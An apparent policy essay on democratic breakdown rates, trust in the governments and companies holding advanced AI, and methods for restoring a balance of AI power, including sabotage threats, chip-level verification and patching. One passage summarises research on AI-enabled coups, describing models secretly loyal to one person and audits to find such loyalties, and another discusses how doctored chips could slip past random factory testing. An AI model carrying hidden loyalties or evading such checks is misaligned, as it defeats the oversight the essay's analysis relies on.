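*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) examined every democracy from 1900 to 2019 for sustained declines of at least 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. Such declines began 96 times in 4,374 country-years, a rate of 2.2 per cent a year, and the rate since 1993 has been 2.7 per cent. Of the 84 declines that were over by 2019, 65 (77 per cent) had ended in the breakdown of democracy. In a later count, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates the world's governments, found that 41 of 49 declines since 1994 (84 per cent) had ended that way. On the paper's figures since 1993, an average democracy has about a 2.1 per cent chance each year of starting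 a decline that ends in breakdown.

The institute's latest survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), lists 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 are no longer democracies. The number of liberal democracies, which have fair elections as well as courts and legislatures that can check the government, fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, a net loss of about 2.3 per cent a year.

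The United States is among the countries that dropped out of this group. Its score for liberal democracy fell by 24 per cent in 2025, taking it from 20th to 51st out of 179. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall since 2000. Five of them had military coups, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president seized extra powers. The American scores for elections held steady, although they rest on the 2024 vote. The country is also close enough to the dividing line that it may still belong in the higher group.

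Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, had reached a much more reassuring conclusion about the United States. Treisman's statistical model uses features such as income, economic growth and years of democracy to estimate a country's risk of democratic breakdown. For the United States, the yearly risk ranged from almost zero to 0.6 per cent, depending on which database's definition of democracy was used. Apart from cases of foreign occupation, no democracy had failed with an income per person above about $26,000 or after lasting more than 52 years, and the United States was far above both figures.

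| What might happen | Yearly risk | Chance it hasn't happened after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| American democracy breaks down, by V-Dem's definition | 0.07% | 99% | 98% |
| The United States loses its "free" rating from the monitoring group Freedom House | 0.6% | 94% | 83% |
| An average democracy starts a decline that ends in breakdown | 2.1% | 81% | 53% |
| An average democracy starts a sustained decline | 2.7% | 76% | 44% |

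The two American rows come from Treisman's model. The country's decline in 2025 doesn't refute them, because V-Dem still classes the United States as a democracy. But the model has underestimated breakdowns before. Using data up to 1999, a simple version predicted 19 breakdowns by V-Dem's definition between 2000 and 2018, and there were 40. It was much more accurate with other definitions. In *Democratic Resilience in the United States*, Kaufman accepts that wealth helps democracies survive, but takes the American case as proof that rich ones can still become much less democratic.

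Treisman's low figures are a good reason not to expect an American dictatorship. They are less reassuring to a country that relies on American restraint, because a fully democratic government can still break a promise.

### A new government without a breakdown

Americans elected a president 20 times between 1948 and 2024, and the White House changed parties after 11 of those elections, including the last three. That is about a 14 per cent chance of a change each year. If the incoming government abandons a particular commitment after one in five of these changes, the commitment has about a 3 per cent chance of being abandoned each year, even if democracy is working perfectly.

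Companies can change faster. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The episode showed that people could not rely on that board to restrain the company's executives.

### Britain and the McMahon Act

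Britain relied on a promise about the atomic bomb that the United States did not keep. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, they agreed that collaboration would continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it.

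Roosevelt died seven months later. The Americans had misplaced their copy of the Hyde Park agreement, and the British had to supply a copy of theirs. Both agreements were secret, so most members of Congress did not know about them when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act. The act barred the American government from sharing secret information about the bomb with any other country, including Britain, which had helped to build it. Leading senators were appalled to learn in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and Britain gave up the veto in January 1948.

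Nobody in Washington had turned against Britain, but the man who made the promise had died, and the legislators who broke it had never heard of it. Britain responded by building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, more because of Britain's hydrogen bomb and the shock of the Soviet satellite Sputnik than because of the wartime promises.

### Iran on both sides of a broken assumption

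In Iran, the United States made the opposite mistake of trusting a recipient. Its Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, but some of the technology and trained people later ended up in weapons programmes, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Iran received a research reactor, which started up in 1967, and highly enriched uranium to fuel it. In the 1970s the shah, Iran's monarch, also ordered 80 F-14s, among the best fighter aircraft the United States had.

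On New Year's Eve 1977 President Jimmy Carter toasted Iran as "an island of stability". The shah fled just over a year later. A government that regarded the United States as its chief enemy inherited the reactor and 79 of the aircraft. When Iran began to enrich uranium to nearly 20 per cent in 2010, it said it needed the uranium to fuel that reactor.

Iran's leaders later also saw a new government abandon its predecessor's commitment. In 2015 they agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit uranium enrichment and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators had warned them in an open letter that the next president could revoke it with the stroke of a pen. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored the sanctions.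 A year later Iran started to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

These cases are famous because trust failed in them, so we can't use them to estimate how often it fails. The 1958 nuclear agreement between the United States and Britain has survived every election in both countries since. Britain already had its own weapons when it signed, and both sides had something to lose by leaving.

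### Washington's AI policy in 2025 and 2026

American AI policy has changed even faster. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China remained shut out. The Trump administration rescinded the rule four months later, two days before it was due to take effect, because it "would have stifled American innovation", as Dodge and Hochberg recount. Many of the countries that faced limits were glad.

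In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Each side thought it was the more responsible judge of how to use the technology, and no neutral body could decide between them.

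The government had favoured very light regulation until Anthropic announced Mythos in April. On 2 June, according to the Stimson Center, an executive order set up federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic found the ban too complicated to apply and withdrew both models from everyone. Customers abroad lost access to Fable within days of its release, through no fault of their own.

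Mallaby points out that OpenAI also had a powerful hacking model and received no such order. Because the order came after the quarrel with the Pentagon, the Stimson Center suspects that the government may be using safety measures partly to discipline companies that displease it. This is unproven, and the flaw in Fable's safeguards could explain the order on its own. But other governments have to plan for both possibilities, and the Stimson Center expects some to turn to Chinese models.

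Trump's public statements also varied within a single presidency. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). Three weeks later he set up a task force under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). A foreign government could hardly have used the first remark to predict the rest, even though a careful reader can reconcile them.

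### Seizing power from within

A holder can also change because somebody inside it takes over. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* has recorded 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies worldwide since 1945. Almost six coups succeeded each year, so if the world had about 150 countries on average over this period, each country's yearly risk of a successful coup was close to 4 per cent.

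This average is weak evidence about the countries that lead in AI. *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, a coup researcher's article in allAfrica, reports that coups have become rarer worldwide but the risk in Africa is still comparatively high, with ten successful coups in eight countries between 2020 and October 2025. The standard definition of a coup, from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, also covers only attempts to remove the person in charge. It leaves out elected leaders who dismantle democracy from office, and Treisman finds that such leaders now end more democracies than coups do.

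Both routes have so far required many people to cooperate. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough legislators got inside to vote the decree down, many soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and Yoon lifted the decree within hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could remove this protection, even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. Someone could build a model that appeared to serve everyone but was secretly loyal to one person. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to stage a coup. Forethought, the research organisation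 that published the study, considers leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials most likely to try.

Hidden loyalties would make a trustworthy holder harder to identify, because a country could choose an honest holder whose AI secretly answered to somebody else. Restrictions that keep a dangerous model away from criminals also leave it in fewer hands, which can increase the danger from insiders.

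Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, enforced rules against misuse and shared access to the best systems. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing access within a country works like a small balance of power. It limits what any one person can do, and it doesn't require giving anything to a foreign rival.

Nobody has data on coups of this kind, since the systems don't yet exist. If the argument is right, past rates of breakdown are a poor guide, because the risk rises just when the capability becomes worth seizing. If the risk of breakdown is 1 per cent a year, the chance of 20 years without one is 82 per cent. If the risk rises to 20 per cent in just one of those years, that chance falls to 66 per cent.

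### Do constitutions, courts and treaties bind successors?

Defenders of relying on one side can reply that their trust is in institutions, which outlast the people who run them. There is good evidence for part of this. Boese and colleagues found that democracies with strong courts and a long democratic past were less likely to start declining, and more likely to survive if they did. Wealthier democracies were also less likely to start declining, but wealth was not associated with surviving a decline. Nord and colleagues count ten countries that are now recovering from a decline, five of which, including Brazil and Poland, reversed it before democracy broke down.

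But a determined government can often get around a particular obstacle. In Nord and colleagues' data, the American legislature's power to check the president shrank by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. The Supreme Court did rule against Trump's tariffs, but he then imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law.

Treaties have a similar weakness, because a country can obey one and then legally leave it. Dodge and Hochberg oppose AI arms control because they think the United States would obey a treaty, since its courts enforce the law, while China would cheat. Even if they are right about American obedience, the United States could still withdraw. In 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, it left the treaty that had limited missile defences for three decades. Six months' notice can help other countries revive a weapons programme or negotiate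 a new agreement, but it is much less useful if the departing country already has a cyberweapon ready to use.

Domestic law also protects citizens more than foreigners. An American company can challenge an order in an American court, and American voters can remove the government that issued it. The foreign nationals who lost access to Fable could do neither. Laws and courts lower *h* and usually give some warning, but they lower it less for foreigners.

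### Partners change governments too

The same argument counts against restoring a balance, because a balance depends on more governments, any of which can change. If five states share a capability and each has an independent 3 per cent risk per year of becoming untrustworthy, the chance that all five are still trustworthy after ten years is 22 per cent. President Richard Nixon armed the shah partly so that Iran would keep order in the Persian Gulf on America's behalf.

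A balance doesn't need all five to be trustworthy, however. The United States never trusted the Soviet Union, yet deterrence worked tolerably well. A balance does need each member to keep control of what it has, and the others to be able to deter that member or defend themselves against it. A new government may fail to meet either condition, as revolutionary states sometimes do. But if a single holder turns bad, no equal is left to resist it. Counting trustworthy governments can't show which arrangement is safer overall, because that also depends on how likely each arrangement is to end in catastrophe.

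Sharing is also hard to reverse. After 1979 the United States could stop selling Iran spare parts, and many of Iran's F-14s could no longer fly. A country that releases a model's weights has no such control, because the copies keep working without further supplies. If the country instead runs the model on its own computers and gives its partners access, it can cut off any partner that turns hostile. But those partners then rely on one holder again, and they can lose access overnight, as Fable's foreign customers did in June.

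## How could a balance be restored, and does each way work?

After a capability shift, the countries that are behind can try to catch up, or the leader can share what it has. Rivals can also threaten to disable the leader's project, or all sides can accept limits that each can check. Another option is to leave the lead in place and make everyone else harder to hurt. These methods differ mainly in how long they take and who has to trust whom.

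### Catching up

A country that builds its own models and chips needs nobody's consent, and nobody can later take them away. But computing power takes much longer to match than model quality. Chinese developers trail American ones by months in model quality, while the United States has about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. Even if American capacity stopped growing, China would need 3.5 times its present capacity to reduce the ratio to two to one. If both countries double their capacity every year, the ratio stays the same. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

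Buying chips is quicker, and the seller can control the pace. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license exports of the H200, from the American company Nvidia's second-best tier of chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision, arguing that AI progress had reached a plateau and that strict controls would therefore mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. AI has advanced quickly since then, so only the commercial part of the argument remains.

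The sales have done little to narrow the gap. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes an impasse over them around the time of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. In November Bessent attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips. A buyer has good reason to make its own if it can't be sure the seller will keep selling. Three days before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen that month, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, this time covering chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. China can also withhold things the United States needs. After the May summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* noted that China had suspended its export controls on rare earths and critical minerals, but only until November.

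Theft can work faster than either development or trade. Whoever steals a model's trained parameters has the model's full ability as soon as they have chips to run it on. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that companies can keep their models safe from a superpower. If they are right, a country can keep a model to itself only until another superpower is determined enough to steal it. Closing every route for espionage could take years. It would also mean removing many of the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and they would take their skills abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops terrorists and rogue insiders.

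Secrecy weakens theft as a way of restoring a balance, though. Deterrence works only if the leader knows what its rival can do, and a thief wants to keep its theft secret. The leader may therefore go on acting as if it had a monopoly. If it discovers the theft later, it learns of a large shift in power all at once, and large, sudden shifts are the most likely to provoke it.

Training a model on another model's answers is slower and less complete. It can keep a follower close behind the leader, but only while the leader keeps offering the original model.

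### Sharing what the leader has

A leader can run a model on its own computers and let others send it requests. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in a programme called Project Glasswing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) counts 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations. The American government and Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and the European Union said it had received an offer after talks. OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

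Access like this can begin almost at once. It strengthens the recipients' defences without adding an independent holder of the AI, but the company or its government can end the access.

Sharing access with rivals is harder. If China could use an American model to find flaws in the software that runs its hospitals and power grid, it would have one less reason to fear the American lead. However, the two countries use much of the same software, so many of the flaws China found would also exist in American systems.

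A joint project would let several countries help build the model as well as use it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, and compare it to the Baruch Plan. They say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project. Planners in 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants around the world so that no country would gain by seizing those on its territory. That remedy suits data centres less well than reactors, because a government that seizes a single data centre may get a complete copy of the model, which it can run anywhere.

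The most drastic form of sharing is to publish the weights. Everyone gets the model the same day, and nobody can cut them off afterwards. This equalises only the quality of AI, since a country with more chips can still run more copies. Criminals also get the model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model able to help people build weapons of mass destruction might be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it.

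### What can the countries locked out do?

Most governments and central banks did not get access to Mythos Preview. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, describes two choices for "middle powers", countries with some international influence but no AI that matches the leading American or Chinese systems.

The first option is to align with the United States or China. A country can offer public data, energy or preferential treatment to a company in return for its best models or for help with building data centres. Chatham House accepts that this has merit, because the next advance on the scale of Mythos is unlikely to come from anywhere else. But alignment doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis, and hosting data centres does little to protect a country from hackers. Nine days after the Chatham House article appeared on 3 June 2026, the White House barred all foreign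 nationals, including those from close American allies, from using Mythos and Fable.

Chatham House prefers coordination among the middle powers. A loose network that includes the European Union, Britain, Kenya and Japan already shares information about AI risks, and its members could add teams that respond to attacks across borders. They could also bargain as a bloc with AI companies, which want to keep customers' trust and avoid a systemic collapse. Countries such as Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for emergencies.

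Coordination would help the members respond to an attack, but it would not give them a better model. Threatening to take their business elsewhere would also give them little leverage over a company that has more demand than it can serve. A bloc that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have more leverage, because it could threaten to withhold parts of the chip supply chain that the leaders can't quickly replace.

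Since June, locked-out countries have also gained an option that Chatham House did not discuss. In November any government could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well on simulated attacks as the Mythos model released in June. A locked-out country can therefore run a model of that strength under its own control if it has the chips and staff. It will still be months behind, and will depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

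### Threatening to disable the leader's project

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on fear instead of sharing. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. The argument runs as follows:

1. If one state alone controlled superintelligence, it could threaten the survival of every other state. If it built superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone would again be in danger.
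2. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see how it turned out.
3. They could do so fairly easily. AI projects are open to spying and sabotage, and nobody can at present defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A buried one could take three to five times as long to build.
4. A state that understands this expects its bid for a monopoly to fail, so it doesn't make one.

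The threatened responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattack and finally physical attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the situation between the major powers, whether or not anyone has announced it. The standoff needs no treaty and would delay superintelligence, but they don't want it to last forever. While it holds, states that want the benefits of better AI would have a reason to accept inspection, because a project that others can check is less likely to be attacked.

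The threat of sabotage deters a leader only if sabotage is very likely to succeed, whereas nuclear deterrence can work with a small chance of retaliation because the leader would lose far more. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100 to the leader, and losing its project to sabotage would mean a loss of 20. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, trying for the monopoly is worth 100(1 − *s*) − 20*s*, so the leader should try unless *s* is above 83 per cent. If failure instead meant nuclear retaliation and a loss of 10,000, trying would stop being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation reached 1 per cent. Sabotage would have to be even more reliable if a monopoly is worth as much as its proponents believe.

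Hendrycks and colleagues also mention threats against things other than AI projects. If these threats raised the loss from failure to 100, a 50 per cent chance would be enough. But such threats are closer to ordinary threats of war and, like them, are hard to make believable.

### Would anyone know when to carry out the threat?

A rival has to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary work. Suppose one in twenty large AI projects is such a bid, and a good intelligence service recognises 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

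The paper responds that the threat gives states leverage to demand inspections. It suggests that AI systems could one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, without passing on any secrets. If this cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, 83 per cent of the alarms would be real. However, the balance would then depend mostly on the inspections, which a state might accept for reasons other than the threat.

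Even a state that could see everything in a rival's laboratory would still have to decide when to act. An essay by a RAND researcher rejected the plan partly because AI has no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one. They distinguish AI that helps people do AI research from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research by itself. This is a sensible place to draw the line, and Amodei's proposed speed limit aims at something similar. But companies are approaching it gradually. If AI does a quarter of the research one year and half the next, and the building looks the same from outside, a rival has to either attack over a small step or keep accepting small steps until AI does all the research.

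Covert sabotage also fits poorly with deterrence, because states deter by making their threats known and covert sabotage works by going unnoticed. Large training runs also fail for innocent reasons, so a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for a fault in its own software and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear beforehand, so that nobody misreads a limited attack as the start of a war. They would also put data centres far from cities and favour cyberattacks over bombs. These last two measures would make an attack less deadly, but might also make leaders more willing to order one.

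MAIM differs most from nuclear deterrence in who benefits from going first. Second-strike capability makes it safe to wait, because an attack gains nothing, but under MAIM waiting is dangerous, because sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. An attacker that disables its rival's project and keeps its own can also gain the kind of lead it said it feared its rival would get. The victim could disable the attacker's project in return, but only if its own means of sabotage survive and still work against the attacker's defences. AI that is very good at securing software might prevent the leader's rivals from doing this just when they most needed to.

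The historical evidence for the idea is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged equipment at an Iranian enrichment plant. Stuxnet slowed Iran's programme, but Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. They also recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. MAIM may describe well what a frightened government would be tempted to do, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect calm, since the leading side might gamble that its rivals would hesitate as the United States did.

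### Limits that each side can check

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Verification is meant to remove that suspicion. Computing power is the easiest to verify, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Governments can register them, and a chip can be located to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to reach it from several known places. That is accurate enough to show which country the chip is in, but its location doesn't show what it is being used for.

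Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way to check how advanced AI chips are used. They would fit each chip with a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", inside an enclosure that reacts to tampering. It could make checkable statements about what the chip had done and bind the chip to rules about what it would do. For example, it might certify that a chip had taken no part in a training run above an agreed size, without revealing anything else about the owner's work.

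Whoever designs such a device could hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to address this. Rivals could review an existing design together, or create a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless the two agreed. A secret weakness in one would then be useless without the other. Duplicating parts raises the cost, perhaps from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price, but Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable.

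Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one of *n* doctored chips is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Doctored chips | Chance that testing catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

This test alone would probably expose a secret project to train a forbidden model, because the training would need a great many chips. But the test is nearly useless for detecting a finished model being smuggled out of the system, which might take only one doctored chip. Aarne and Petrie therefore add other layers, including cameras, on-site staff from each bloc, a registry of chips and factories, and national intelligence services looking for cheating.

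The slowest part would be replacing the chips already in use. If world capacity doubled each year and every new chip carried the device, the old chips would still make up an eighth of the total after three years. Inspectors would have to monitor the old chips by other means. There is also no international body yet to run the system.

Aarne and Petrie list "balance of power guarantees" among the possible uses. The simplest might cap the share of computing power that any member could use to train new models, so that no one could secretly get far ahead. A guarantee against undermining nuclear deterrents would be harder to design, because counting a chip's calculations is much easier than identifying their purpose. A program that detects submarines in ocean noise may closely resemble one that tracks whales. Governments would probably need human inspectors at declared military sites, or a general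 limit on computing low enough to slow all work.

They also discuss "sovereignty guarantees", which they weigh against the power to stop a bid for dominance. A mechanism strong enough to stop one could also switch off the AI that a country's banks and hospitals depend on. If one government controlled the rules, the system would again leave a single side in control, which it was meant to end. The proposed safeguards include requiring consensus among designated approvers before any rule changes, and a basic set of rules that serves as a bill of rights. In effect, the approvers would have a veto, which Baruch refused to allow in 1946. A veto makes the system safer to join but slower to adapt, and AI may change faster than its members can agree.

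### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks between the two governments are far from anything of this kind. In 2024 they agreed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their talks on AI safety then lapsed until the May 2026 summit, after which China announced a new dialogue but gave no date.

The September summit in Washington went a little further. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that it ended without a formal agreement on AI, though American officials had announced plans for a line to report incidents. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Before the next summit, Bessent said the dialogue would share methods for testing models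 and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews's copy of the story adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They involve no verification or enforcement, and they don't restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power. The alert channel serves the same purpose as the promise in the 1990 joint statement to guard against a war started by accident or by an unexpected breakthrough. But the two governments that issued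 that statement also agreed in 1990 to tell each other every year what weapons they planned to add, and the AI talks have produced nothing comparable.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Such a rule could prevent some disasters, though neither side can see whether the other obeys it. It also limits how a country uses AI in war without limiting how far ahead it can get. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

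According to Xinhua, the two governments will also draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase dates from the Beijing summit, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* warns that the two governments understand it differently. Washington wanted competition to be manageable enough to bring economic and political benefits, while Beijing wanted to change how the two countries talk about status and rules of conduct. Neither government was using "strategic stability" in the narrow sense that nuclear strategists do.

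Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined Trump and Xi in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that the three leaders announced no arms control talks.

The goodwill in Shenzhen was also very personal. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two men expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, long before a system of verified limits could be fully in place, even if work on it began now.

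### Protecting those exposed

The remaining method is for other countries to make their own computers harder to break into, leaving the leader's technology alone. If the worst thing an AI can do is break into computers, this makes those countries safer. It requires little trust, since a country can test its own repairs, and it threatens nobody. It belongs in the safest of Jervis's four cases, where defence works and looks different from attack.

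Repairs take time, which is the reason to delay a model's release until defenders have had a chance to use it. Chatham House points out that the 30-day testing period in the American executive order of June 2026 is voluntary, and that some companies reportedly lobbied against an earlier version with a longer period.

Thirty days is a short time for the slowest owners to repair their systems. Suppose well-run companies fix half of their remaining weak systems every month, while hospitals take six months to fix half of theirs.

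| Time before attackers get the model | Weak systems left in companies | Weak systems left in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 89% |
| 7 months | Under 1% | 45% |

Roughly seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, a comparable model was free to download. An attack in 2017 shows how much it matters when owners are slow to install repairs. A self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, until a researcher found a way to switch it off. Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw it exploited two months before the attack, but many owners had not installed it.

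A developer that delays releasing a model can't make its competitors do the same, so the delay is useful only until one of them publishes an equally capable model. A longer delay in the United States would therefore achieve little without a similar practice in China. If the new dialogue leads to shared testing methods, an agreed waiting period would be a natural next step, and each side could check the other's compliance by looking at release dates.

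For nuclear-armed states, the most valuable protection is a command system that AI can't disrupt. They can adopt Fearon's suggestions of strict isolation and printed random codes without a rival's permission. As McNamara told the Senate, a rival that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire early. It also has less reason to attack the leader's AI project. A leader that wants only safety should therefore welcome these measures in other countries. But they don't help countries without nuclear weapons, and they wouldn't stop a leader from dominating disputes too small to risk a nuclear war over.

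### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Trust required | Effect on crisis stability | Risk of proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Building models and chips** | Months for models, years for chips | None | Mild if gradual | Adds a holder |
| **Buying chips** | Months | Buyer must expect sales to continue | Mild, since the seller sets the pace | Moderate |
| **Stealing a model** | Almost immediate | None | Harmful if the leader finds out suddenly | Adds a holder, perhaps one with weaker security |
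| **Access to the leader's model** | Days or weeks | High, since the leader can end it | Slightly helpful | Low |
| **Joint project** | Years | High | Helpful if no member can seize the model | Moderate |
| **Publishing weights** | Immediate | None after release | Uncertain | Highest |
| **Threatening sabotage** | Immediate | Little, but threats must be believable | Harmful, since it rewards acting early | Low |
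| **Verified limits** | Years | Moderate, falling as checks improve | Helpful if the checks work | Low |
| **Patching and hardening** | Weeks to years | Little | Helpful | Low |

Some of these methods conflict with each other. Threats of sabotage work only while data centres remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, just as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. But if a rival can sabotage a data centre, it can probably also steal from it. Hardware guarantees would require Chinese inspectors in the factories that make American chips, while American export policy is meant to keep China away from the same technology. Protection conflicts least with the other methods, and it can begin before any agreement is reached.

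## Do more holders and closer races make catastrophe more likely?

The main objection to a balance is that several ways of restoring one give more actors a dangerous capability or narrow the gap between rivals. Every extra holder may misuse the capability, let it be stolen or have an accident, and developers in a close race have less time to make their technology safe.

### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of the bomb

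Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, took the unpopular position that more nuclear-armed states might make the world safer, as long as their number grew slowly. In 1854 Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War because they expected an easy win and could survive a defeat. A government facing a nuclear power can't think that way, because even a small retaliation would destroy cities. Leaders don't have to be good or clever to see this, so Waltz was not very worried about who the new holders would be.

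He thought highly unstable governments were unlikely to start a nuclear programme, because such programmes take years of steady work to pay off. A programme begun in calmer times might still produce a bomb during later turmoil, but the factions in a civil war would struggle to find a use for it. He also doubted that bitter neighbours were a special danger, since nuclear weapons had made the Soviet Union and China more careful with each other along their very long border.

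Scott Sagan argued the opposite, that "more will be worse", in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, which he wrote with Waltz. Armed forces are organisations with their own habits and interests, so they may not act as the sensible state in Waltz's reasoning would. Sagan expected accidents, miscalculations and organisational biases to make deterrence fail eventually. There were examples of what he feared during the Cold War, when American generals argued for preventive war and Soviet officers shot down a spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow.

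Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That is true of accidents that lead to nuclear war, but a world without the bomb also had catastrophic wars. Waltz also made the untested claim that if deterrence failed, a "few judiciously delivered warheads" would quickly calm things down, as quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*.

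Waltz counted seven nuclear states in 1981, and there are nine today. They have not fought a nuclear war, which is mildly encouraging, but the weapons spread as slowly as he had hoped. We can therefore infer little from this record about a capability that reaches dozens of countries in a year.

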